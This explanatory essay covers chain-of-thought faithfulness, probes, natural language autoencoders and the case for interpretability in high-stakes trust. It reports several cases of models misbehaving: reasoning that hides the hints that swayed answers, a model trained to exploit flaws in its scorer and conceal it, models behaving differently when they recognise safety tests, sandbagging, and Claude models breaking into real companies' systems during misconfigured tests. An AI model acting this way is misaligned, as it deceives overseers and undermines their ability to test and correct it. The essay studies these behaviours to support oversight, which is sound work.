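| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These rates are for the reasoning, which the person asking often doesn't see. A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. An applicant who received only the final answer from such a model would not learn about the manager's note, but an auditor with the full record probably would.

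Young's higher scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in his test and 39 per cent in Anthropic's, but his hints were more explicit, his criterion for an acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed in between. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), he scored the same data with three classifiers and got overall rates of 74.4, 82.6 and 69.7 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B came first by one method and seventh by another. Some classifiers accept any mention of the hint, while others require the reasoning to depend on it.

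Chance may also lower the scores a little. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature 0, where answers can still vary. If a model switched to the hinted option by chance, there was no influence to acknowledge. The test also detects only whether a model fails to mention the hint that influenced it. A chain of thought could mention the professor and still misdescribe everything else that led to the answer.

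*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the hint in the model's reasoning. The researchers inserted a thought that the model should leave out an expected item, such as Einstein, and gave a reason. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and others were openly hateful towards humans. The researchers then checked whether the model disclosed this reason for the omission. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts changed the answers but the models didn't report them, so their explanations were unfaithful.

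### Comparing written reasoning with what happens inside

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by looking for the answer in the network before the text reveals it. They can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, or stop the model early and make it answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares both methods with a program that reads only the written reasoning. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probe could often predict the final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. The paper's measure of this gap was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, a set of harder science questions. The model seems to have written much of its reasoning on the easy questions after it had already settled on an answer, while it apparently needed the reasoning to answer the hard ones.

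This fits a 2025 finding, cited in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), that chains of thought may be more faithful on harder tasks. Banks may therefore get less faithful explanations for routine loan refusals, which are probably easy cases.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports an example in which the decision does seem to form late. The researchers took a model that could either act or abstain and probed it at four points in its reasoning. They scored the probe by how often it could correctly rank a random pair of cases, one of each decision, so guessing would score 0.5. The score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a prediction from the input text alone, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. But they warn that a probe at the end may only be picking up what the model has already written, so its agreement with the stated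 reason doesn't show that the reason existed beforehand.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, compare a model's written chain of thought with attribution graphs. Tracing the whole chain would take too much computation, so they pick a few important words in each sentence, partly by replacing a word and seeing how much the continuation changes. They trace the internal features behind those words and compress each sentence's graph into a list of numbers. They then build two maps of how the sentences relate, one from these graphs and one from the model's representation of the written sentences. They treat a large difference between the maps as a sign of unfaithfulness.

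The method beat the tested alternatives on four datasets. However, the graphs are approximate, and the labels that define success come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody has a record of the true process. The score could help an auditor decide which chains of thought to examine first, but it doesn't identify the real reason for a decision.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of an answer helps a second model predict the first model's other answers. As a control, it substitutes explanations from unrelated models that gave the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful in every model family tested, including one that doesn't write out its reasoning first. So the explanations contain some real information about the model, even though they can leave out the most important cause in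 a particular case.

### Training models to describe themselves

If models describe themselves badly because nothing in their training rewards accuracy about themselves, more suitable training might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first ran experiments on a model to get correct answers, then trained a copy to predict them. They set three tasks:

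- describe what kind of text activates an internal feature
- predict what happens to the output if researchers replace some activations with those from another prompt
- predict whether the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint, and to what.

They needed two controls, an untrained copy to show the effect of training, and a different model trained on the same data to show whether being a copy helps. When the target was Qwen3-8B, the percentages of completely correct predictions were:

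| Model making the prediction | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Training clearly works, and the copy has an advantage, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. Some of that advantage may arise simply because a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. On the first task, a closely related older model described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as a copy did, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

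*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used more natural cases. Its program looks for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompt and runs the model again, usually 30 times, to find the cause. For example, when asked to explain some code, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

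Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved a great deal, on new cases and on hint tests that weren't in their training, but they only about matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that simply read the transcript. Each model also did as well when trained on data about the other as when trained on data about itself, so the results showed no sign of privileged access.

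When models were trained to write explanations in their own words, the explanations helped weak models predict the target model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific, confident but wrong claims about what would change the outcome. An applicant would also have trouble spotting these errors. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can test the change directly instead of asking for a prediction.

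### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns a model's activations into English without asking the model anything. An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from it. In a *natural language autoencoder*, the code is a piece of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from three copies of the same language model:

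1. The first copy, the *target*, stays unchanged. Researchers run it on some text and record its activation, a long list of numbers, at one word and one layer.
2. The second copy, the *verbaliser*, receives this activation in its prompt, in a place where a word would normally go. It writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The third copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces a list of numbers.
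4. A program measures the squared distance between this list and the original activation. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match.

They report the quality of the match as

1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation),

so 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

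This goal doesn't require readable English, and some early versions produced garbled text while the match kept improving. The researchers therefore first train the verbaliser on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and they penalise it for straying far from that style. These steps make the descriptions fluent, so their fluency isn't evidence that they are right.

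The descriptions have still been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the reply began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which a prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. These examples explain why training produced this behavior, which a chain of thought rarely could.

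They also tested a description by editing it. As Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Opus 4.6's activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line with the new rhyme.

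### Hidden motives and signs of a test

The researchers tested the method in an *auditing game*, in which an investigator has to discover why a model behaves strangely. Anthropic had trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores models' answers during training, and to conceal this. The target had learned about the flaws from documents about an invented academic study, and its habits included putting chocolate in recipes. The investigator, another Claude model, did not have access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it found the underlying motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

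That is an improvement, but the investigator still failed more than five times out of six. It also had help that a real auditor might lack, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for the scoring flaws. Versions trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system. When the investigator could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

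The second use concerns safety tests. A model may behave better in a test than in real use if its activations represent the situation as a test, and its written reasoning may not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of the activations at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. This happened on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude.ai. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the figure was 16 per cent, although Claude never mentioned a test in its own text.

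They checked these signs by rewriting test prompts to look more realistic, and by pushing the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested. The number of references mostly moved in the expected direction, which is good evidence that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld argue that it doesn't show the model *believes* it is in a test, because an activation that only responded to artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 points. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the method revealed fewer signs of a test than appeared in the model's own written reasoning.

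### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

Anthropic warns above all that the descriptions contain invented details. In the couplet example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than details like this, which can simply be compared with the text, so Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of words for every activation it reads. Lin and Chanin (2026) repeat the warning about invented details in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post announcing a public version for open models, and call for tests of these descriptions that are hard to game.

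Šekrst and Geld explain why a description can produce a close match and still be partly made up. For example, a description might contain two claims, that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right numbers, so the second, which is the explanation, could be false without making the match any worse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) mentions a similar method by Chalnev, whose descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev concluded only that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

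When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. The effect was weak and applied only to claims about the text the model was reading. Because of this effect, they expected training to reduce the rate of invented claims, but the rate stayed roughly flat.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims increased as the match improved. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, more than 75 per cent of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. The same descriptions were still informative enough for another model to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of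 the time.

The 75 per cent figure should be interpreted with some care, because a claim can lack support in the text and still be true of the activation. A checker would have marked "the user is Russian" as unsupported, since nothing in the English messages showed that the user spoke Russian, yet that claim led to the discovery of the faulty training data.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether the match between the reconstruction and the original depends on the specific claims in a description. He changed claims one at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 he tried. His test misses some real effects, so the true share is probably higher, but most of the score seems to come from the description's general topic. In small artificial models where he knew the right answers,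 he also found private codes, in which the verbaliser used a false word that the reconstructor trained with it had learned to interpret. A reconstructor trained separately couldn't use these codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders, whose descriptions still worked after being paraphrased or translated into French.

Karvonen and colleagues, including several of the autoencoder's developers, ran what is probably the most relevant test for someone who wants to know why a model did something. They gave a strong model the transcript of an odd response and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed it. Access to an autoencoder's descriptions did not improve the model's predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour,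 they stated in only 0.6 per cent of cases that this part of the prompt caused it. In the loan file example, a reader would learn that the activations concern a manager's note and a refusal, but not whether the note led to the refusal.

Šekrst and Geld suggest checking the explanatory part of a description the way the researchers checked the rabbit. An investigator would rewrite only that part and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the match doesn't support the claim. If it does, the investigator can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This works for a rhyme because anyone can read the next line. It is harder for a suspected belief that the model is being tested, because nobody has established how a model with that belief would behave differently from one that had only recognised the format of a benchmark.

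## Whether interpretability is a prerequisite for trust

No method for explaining language models, including asking them, can yet reliably show why a model gave a particular answer. Banks, hospitals and software companies use these models anyway. Many people think they shouldn't, at least where mistakes have serious consequences, because nobody can reasonably trust a model without understanding how it decides. Assessing that view requires a definition of trust.

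### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) say that a person trusts a model if she believes it will keep to some *contract* and accepts that she may suffer if it doesn't. A contract is anything people expect of the model, such as scoring borrowers correctly, treating men and women alike or keeping data private. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state the contract, because a person can reasonably trust a model to do one of these things and not another. A loan officer who would lose nothing from a wrong score doesn't trust the model in this sense, even if she likes it.

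A model is *trustworthy* for a contract if it can keep that contract, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks professional. A company with a large budget may have built both a good interface and a good model, so she may never regret trusting it. Her trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone made the model worse. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for this by measuring people's trust, weakening the model and measuring again. The size of the change matters more than whether trust changes at all, since almost everyone would stop trusting a model after enough serious failures.

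*Reliance* has two meanings in this literature. Jacovi and colleagues use it only for things to which nobody attributes intentions, such as a stool that has to bear one's weight. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use it for the behaviour of following a model's advice. The second meaning is more useful here because it covers a clerk who distrusts a model but has to follow it. It also lets us ask whether someone relies on a model appropriately. A doctor who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95 times out of 100 will usually do well, but she will also accept the five wrong answers.

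Jacovi and colleagues think warranted trust can have two sources. *Intrinsic* trust comes from following the model's real reasoning and finding that it matches what one considers good reasoning, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Being able to read a model isn't enough for intrinsic trust. A layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease without knowing whether the branches make medical sense.

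If extrinsic trust can be warranted, interpretability is not a prerequisite for trust in general. Anyone who thinks it is must show that a model's behaviour alone can't provide good enough grounds for trust, at least in some important cases.

### The argument for interpretability

The case can be set out in three steps:

1. Trust in a model is warranted only if there are good grounds to expect that the model will do what people rely on it for.
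2. When the stakes are high, a record of accuracy does not provide good enough grounds.
3. Only an understanding of how the model decides can supply what the record lacks.

It follows that warranted trust in high-stakes models requires interpretability.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, but it leaves open who must have the grounds. Passengers trust aeroplanes without knowing aerodynamics because they have reason to think other people know it. So even if the argument works, it may require only that somebody understands the model. The serious disagreements are about whether a good record is enough and whether anything except understanding can make up for a poor one.

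### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still aren't sure why it works. The stakes in both cases can be high, and most people would say that doctors who prescribed these drugs because of their good results were justified in trusting them.

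In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring explanations from medical AI. As Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) report in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, he thinks medicine often succeeds by relying on tested associations without a good causal model, so accuracy should come before explanation. Demanding explanations could delay systems that would help patients.

A plausible mechanism can also do harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Randomised trials later found that women who had smaller operations lived just as long. Surgeons understood and believed the theory, but they would have done better to ask for the trials sooner.

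Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave this kind of trust a philosophical basis in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They drew on *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about optics. Durán and Formanek applied this theory to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to follow. They argued that scientists can be justified in trusting a simulation's results if they have reason to think the simulation is reliable. Those reasons can include checks of the program against mathematics and measurements, tests of whether the results hold up under small changes in the assumptions, the history of similar simulations, and experts' knowledge of the subject.

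The theory applies less easily to learned models than to weather simulations. People who simulate the weather usually start with physical equations they understand, even if they can't follow the billion calculations that follow. Nobody writes such equations for a neural network that analyzes scans, so one of the four reasons is much weaker in that case.

Reliabilism also has an old difficulty called the generality problem. A network might be right about 95 per cent of all patients but only 60 per cent of those who have had lung surgery. Both figures describe how reliable the process is, and the theory doesn't settle which one a doctor should use for a patient who has had lung surgery and also has asthma. She would want to know how the network handles scans from patients like this, which she could learn either from how it works or from a large enough test on similar patients.

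Mattioli and Pelillo report that Christian Herzog, and later Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, object that London underestimates what explanations contribute. Herzog wants trust to rest on justification and accountability as well as accuracy, while Boge and Mosig want medical explanations to be tied to testable causal hypotheses. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that prioritizing interpretability is a "lethal prejudice" because it reduces accuracy. They point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems.

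To see why the preference could matter, suppose a black box detects 95 cancers out of 100 and a readable model detects 92. If doctors dismiss one in ten of the black box's correct warnings because they can't make sense of them, but only one in fifty of the readable model's, they will act on about 86 cancers with the black box and 90 with the readable model. Experiments would have to show whether doctors really behave like this. The argument also concerns what makes people willing to depend on a model, and designers could increase that willingness with a false explanation.

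### When a good record is not enough

The comparison with drugs is weakest where a model's future cases differ from its past ones. Jacovi and colleagues say that extrinsic trust is trust in an evaluation. Someone who trusts a model this way assumes that the test cases represent the real ones, that conditions won't change much, and that a good score means the model meets its contract.

A network's results at one hospital may not carry over to another, because the network may have learned something about the first hospital's scanner. A drug trial in one city is usually a fair guide to the drug's effects in another, because human bodies work in much the same way in both places. The photograph classifier that recognised horses by a line of text had an excellent record, but that record depended on the text being in the pictures. Testing a model again in each hospital would catch many such problems,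 but only if the staff realise that something relevant has changed. Knowing what the model uses helps them see which changes matter.

According to Mattioli and Pelillo, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson think that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of a mechanism as well as statistics, since statistics may reflect only a correlation and a supposed mechanism may not work. This standard is stricter than the one doctors apply to lithium, but it fits cases where they have to decide whether a result holds for a new kind of patient.

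The hardest case for London is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because a test on old records would have supported that rating. London answers that a hospital should use a model only for the task it was tested on, and that predicting deaths under normal care is a different task from deciding whom to send home. This is good advice, but properly testing the second task would have meant sending some asthmatic patients home, and a few might have died before anyone stopped the trial. The researchers avoided that risk because they could read the rule about asthma and see what was wrong with it.

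Rare failures are a problem for any record. If a model fails with probability p in each case, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that has handled 3,000 cases perfectly may still fail about once in 1,000. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million cases without a failure, all of them similar to the cases still to come. Drug regulators have the same problem with rare side effects, which are often discovered only after approval. Engineers know enough about steel and loads to calculate what a bridge will bear, so they can rely on that understanding instead of building a million bridges to see how many collapse.

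Models differ most from drugs when they can detect that they are being tested. A pill's chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial, but Anthropic's work with natural language autoencoders suggests that a language model's activations can differ between safety tests and real conversations, so its behaviour may differ too. A test result is evidence that a model is safe only to the extent that an unsafe model would probably have got a different result. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, even a long record of passed tests is almost no evidence that it is safe.

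High stakes therefore lower the failure rate that people can accept, so the record has to be longer, but they don't make a record inadequate by themselves. Step 2 is true when nobody can collect a record that long, when the conditions of use may differ from the test in ways nobody has noticed, and when the model may behave differently because it is being tested. That makes it false for a scan-reading network that has done well in careful trials in many hospitals and does the same job there every day.

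### Other grounds for trust

When a model's track record is not enough to justify trusting it, understanding how the model works can help, but there are other options. A hospital can run a trial that randomly assigns which patients' doctors use the model, then compare how the patients fare. After the trial, it can keep checking the model's predictions against outcomes to detect a rise in errors if the patients or scanners change. A regulator can withdraw a model from use, and a court can make its manufacturer pay for the harm it does, which gives the manufacturer a reason to look for faults.

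Monitoring a model requires data on outcomes, which isn't always available. A bank finds out which approved borrowers fail to repay, but never whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly refuses everyone who has just moved house, the bank's figures may still look perfect. The bank could find the error by lending to a few of these applicants, chosen at random. This would cost money and few banks will want to do it, but it requires no insight into the model.

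People can also check some outputs without knowing how the model reached them. If a program marks a possible fracture on an X-ray, a radiologist can examine the image, but a doctor has no similar way to check a prediction that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of dying within five years. When a doctor can check the output, that check partly makes up for what the record lacks. This may be why Blackman, in a 2025 review of arguments about medical AI, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but doesn't extend it to all medical AI that lacks explainability.

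Step 3 also assumes that looking inside a system is the best way to find out whether it cheats on tests, but Volkswagen's emissions cheating was exposed by testing. From 2009, the company sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from clues such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and cut pollution until the test ended. The discovery began when researchers attached measuring equipment to cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The software didn't recognise this as a test, so the researchers didn't need to understand how it worked. But a language model can use far subtler clues, and nobody may know how to design a test that it wouldn't recognise.

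#### Krishnan's objection

Maya Krishnan attacked the demand for interpretability more directly in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argued that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is hard to tell whether any technique makes an algorithm interpretable. She also thought that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a justification for relying on a model or an assurance that it doesn't discriminate, and that focusing on interpretability makes them overlook other ways to get it.

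To find out whether a bank's model treats women worse, for example, an investigator can compare its error rates for men and women and rerun applications with only the sex changed. Reading the parameters of a large network would take longer and probably reveal less.

Her complaint about the word "interpretable" is now somewhat less convincing. The word is clear enough if it means that people can use the model itself to predict what it would do in changed circumstances, though a writer must still specify which people and which changes. Her point about other methods is harder to answer. The best reply is that outside tests check only what somebody has thought to check. For example, no one at first suspected that a program would sort religious posts by the word "Posting", but a list of influential words made it obvious.

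Krishnan could accept this and still deny that interpretability is a prerequisite, because outside methods can also find odd behaviour nobody had thought of, for example by running a model on thousands of altered prompts. The reply therefore supports the claim that interpretability is a good way to discover faults, perhaps the best in many cases, but it doesn't justify the word "only" in step 3.

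People also need explanations for reasons other than trust. An applicant refused by a bank needs to know the reasons for the decision if she wants to contest it, however accurate the model is. Her claim to an explanation doesn't depend on whether she trusts the bank or should trust it.

#### Current explanations and the single patient

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that after-the-fact explanations don't provide enough understanding of a model to reassure a doctor or patient about a particular decision. They didn't deny that such understanding would be valuable.

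Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and a heatmap highlights part of the right lung. The highlighted area may contain a cloudy patch that a radiologist would consider a sign of pneumonia, but it also contains the edges of ribs, healthy tissue and perhaps a tube. The heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the network, but not what it responded to there. A doctor will tend to assume that it responded to whatever she would have noticed, and become more confident in the diagnosis without good reason. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended that hospitals rely on thorough validation, and considered explanations more useful for checking a model's overall behaviour.

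This objection implies that if only understanding can justify trust, and current explanations don't provide it, then nobody is justified in trusting a high-stakes black box. Someone who believes step 3 could accept this and insist on readable models, as Cynthia Rudin does for different reasons. A model that adds up separate curves for age and blood pressure avoids the heatmap problem, because a doctor can see exactly what each factor contributed.

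*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations only approximate a black box's reasoning, but argues that they can improve users' functional understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify decisions. All of this could be true on average even if an explanation is too unreliable to justify trust in a single case.

Explanations may be better at creating doubt than trust. A doctor has good reason to ignore a diagnosis if the heatmap highlights a label in the corner of the X-ray and nothing in the lungs, but she learns much less if it highlights the lung. Jacovi and colleagues count warranted distrust as a success because it lets people use an imperfect model while avoiding some of its mistakes. But a doctor shouldn't take the lack of a warning as a guarantee that the diagnosis is right, for the reasons Ghassemi and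 colleagues gave.

### The safety case for frontier models

The argument for interpretability is strongest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A network that reads X-rays does one job, and people can list the ways it might fail. Frontier models, by contrast, write software and run other programs with little supervision. Their developers worry about *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals they didn't intend and, in the worst case, hides this from them.

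In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that developers can't confidently predict or rule out harmful behaviour while they don't understand the mechanisms inside their models. Talking to a model is a poor way to find out whether it deceives people, because its answers may themselves be deceptive. He compared it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He added that researchers can't catch a model deceiving people without looking inside it, so the debate about such risks rests on theoretical arguments that some people find convincing and others laughable.

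He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use scans, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment worked. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, but feared that AI might become extremely powerful as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

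Amodei has a good case that a record of good behaviour is not enough. By his own account, his claim that a scan would supply what is missing was a forecast. Researchers had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Researchers have made real progress since then, but much remains to be done before 2027. In Anthropic's auditing game of 2026, an investigator with a natural language autoencoder still missed the model's hidden motive more than five times out of six.

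Researchers at Google DeepMind became more modest about interpretability over the same period. In March 2025 some of them reported that sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and they gave this line of work a lower priority. In May Neel Nanda, who leads the company's work on the inner mechanisms of models, argued in the post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence. In December he and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems where they could measure whether a method helped.

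This approach assumes that neither behavioural testing nor inspection is reliable alone. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and an internal probe also misses 20 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the two together miss only 4 per cent. A second behavioural test would add little if it missed the same models as the first, whereas a probe may catch a dangerous model whose answers seem safe. Interpretability can therefore contribute a great deal to trust even if it falls far short of a complete account of the model.

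### What METR's reviews found

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined how much trust Anthropic's evidence supports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Its supporting claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any such undetected misalignment. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, Anthropic's training of the new ones, and its assessment of their behaviour. The report's listed limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

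Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or to training for good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

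This is a counterexample to the claim that only understanding can justify trust, because people can have good grounds for expecting no catastrophe from a model they don't understand if it isn't capable of causing one. Those grounds don't last as models improve. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed that the risk was low, partly because of the models' limited abilities, but had warned that misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed in the evaluations. By November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research, although it again judged the catastrophic risk to be low.

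Tests of ability can also mislead, because a model could do badly on purpose to seem harmless, which researchers call *sandbagging*. People who trust a model because it seems incapable are assuming that it isn't sandbagging, or that it isn't capable enough to do it well.

Outside reviewers give the public a reason for trust that doesn't depend on the public's own understanding. The strength of that reason depends on what the reviewers can see and say. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely share its main conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so readers have to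 trust METR about much of what led to those conclusions.

The arrangement has already been useful in one unplanned way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's partner had misconfigured the tests, so models that had been told they were in a simulation had internet access. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering material to share with METR, it discovered transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Records and outside scrutiny revealed the faults, but only after the models had entered the systems.

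In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra questions whether outsiders have much to verify yet. She writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to pass. An accountable institution can check claims against a standard, but it has less to offer when nobody knows what the standard should be.

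### What each kind of trust needs

A patient needs only step 1, and other people can satisfy most of it for her. Mattioli and Pelillo describe an account by Stephen Holland and David Stocks on which patients rely on doctors for ordinary competence but, when especially vulnerable, also need to believe that the doctor will consider their individual needs. A diagram of a network would not give them that belief. A patient's trust is warranted if her doctor and hospital have good grounds for using the model and would take responsibility if they were wrong. She may still want an explanation to help her choose between treatments, but it would mostly be about her illness.

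The doctor needs step 2 as well, because she can't tell from an average success rate whether this patient is an exception. She needs step 3 less often. If she can check the output herself, or if trials have shown how the model performs on patients like this one, she can manage without knowing how it works. She needs someone to understand the model when neither is possible, and especially when she would use its prediction to change the care that the prediction depends on, as with asthma and pneumonia.

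A regulator should assume that step 2 is true until a manufacturer shows otherwise, because the approved model will be used in hospitals and on patients the manufacturer has never seen. If the model has a fixed task, the regulator can usually do without step 3 by requiring trials at several sites, continued monitoring and a way to withdraw the model quickly. These measures work less well for a frontier model, which has no fixed task and may detect that it is being tested. For such a model, the regulator needs evidence beyond its behaviour in tests, and reviewers who are free to publish that evidence.

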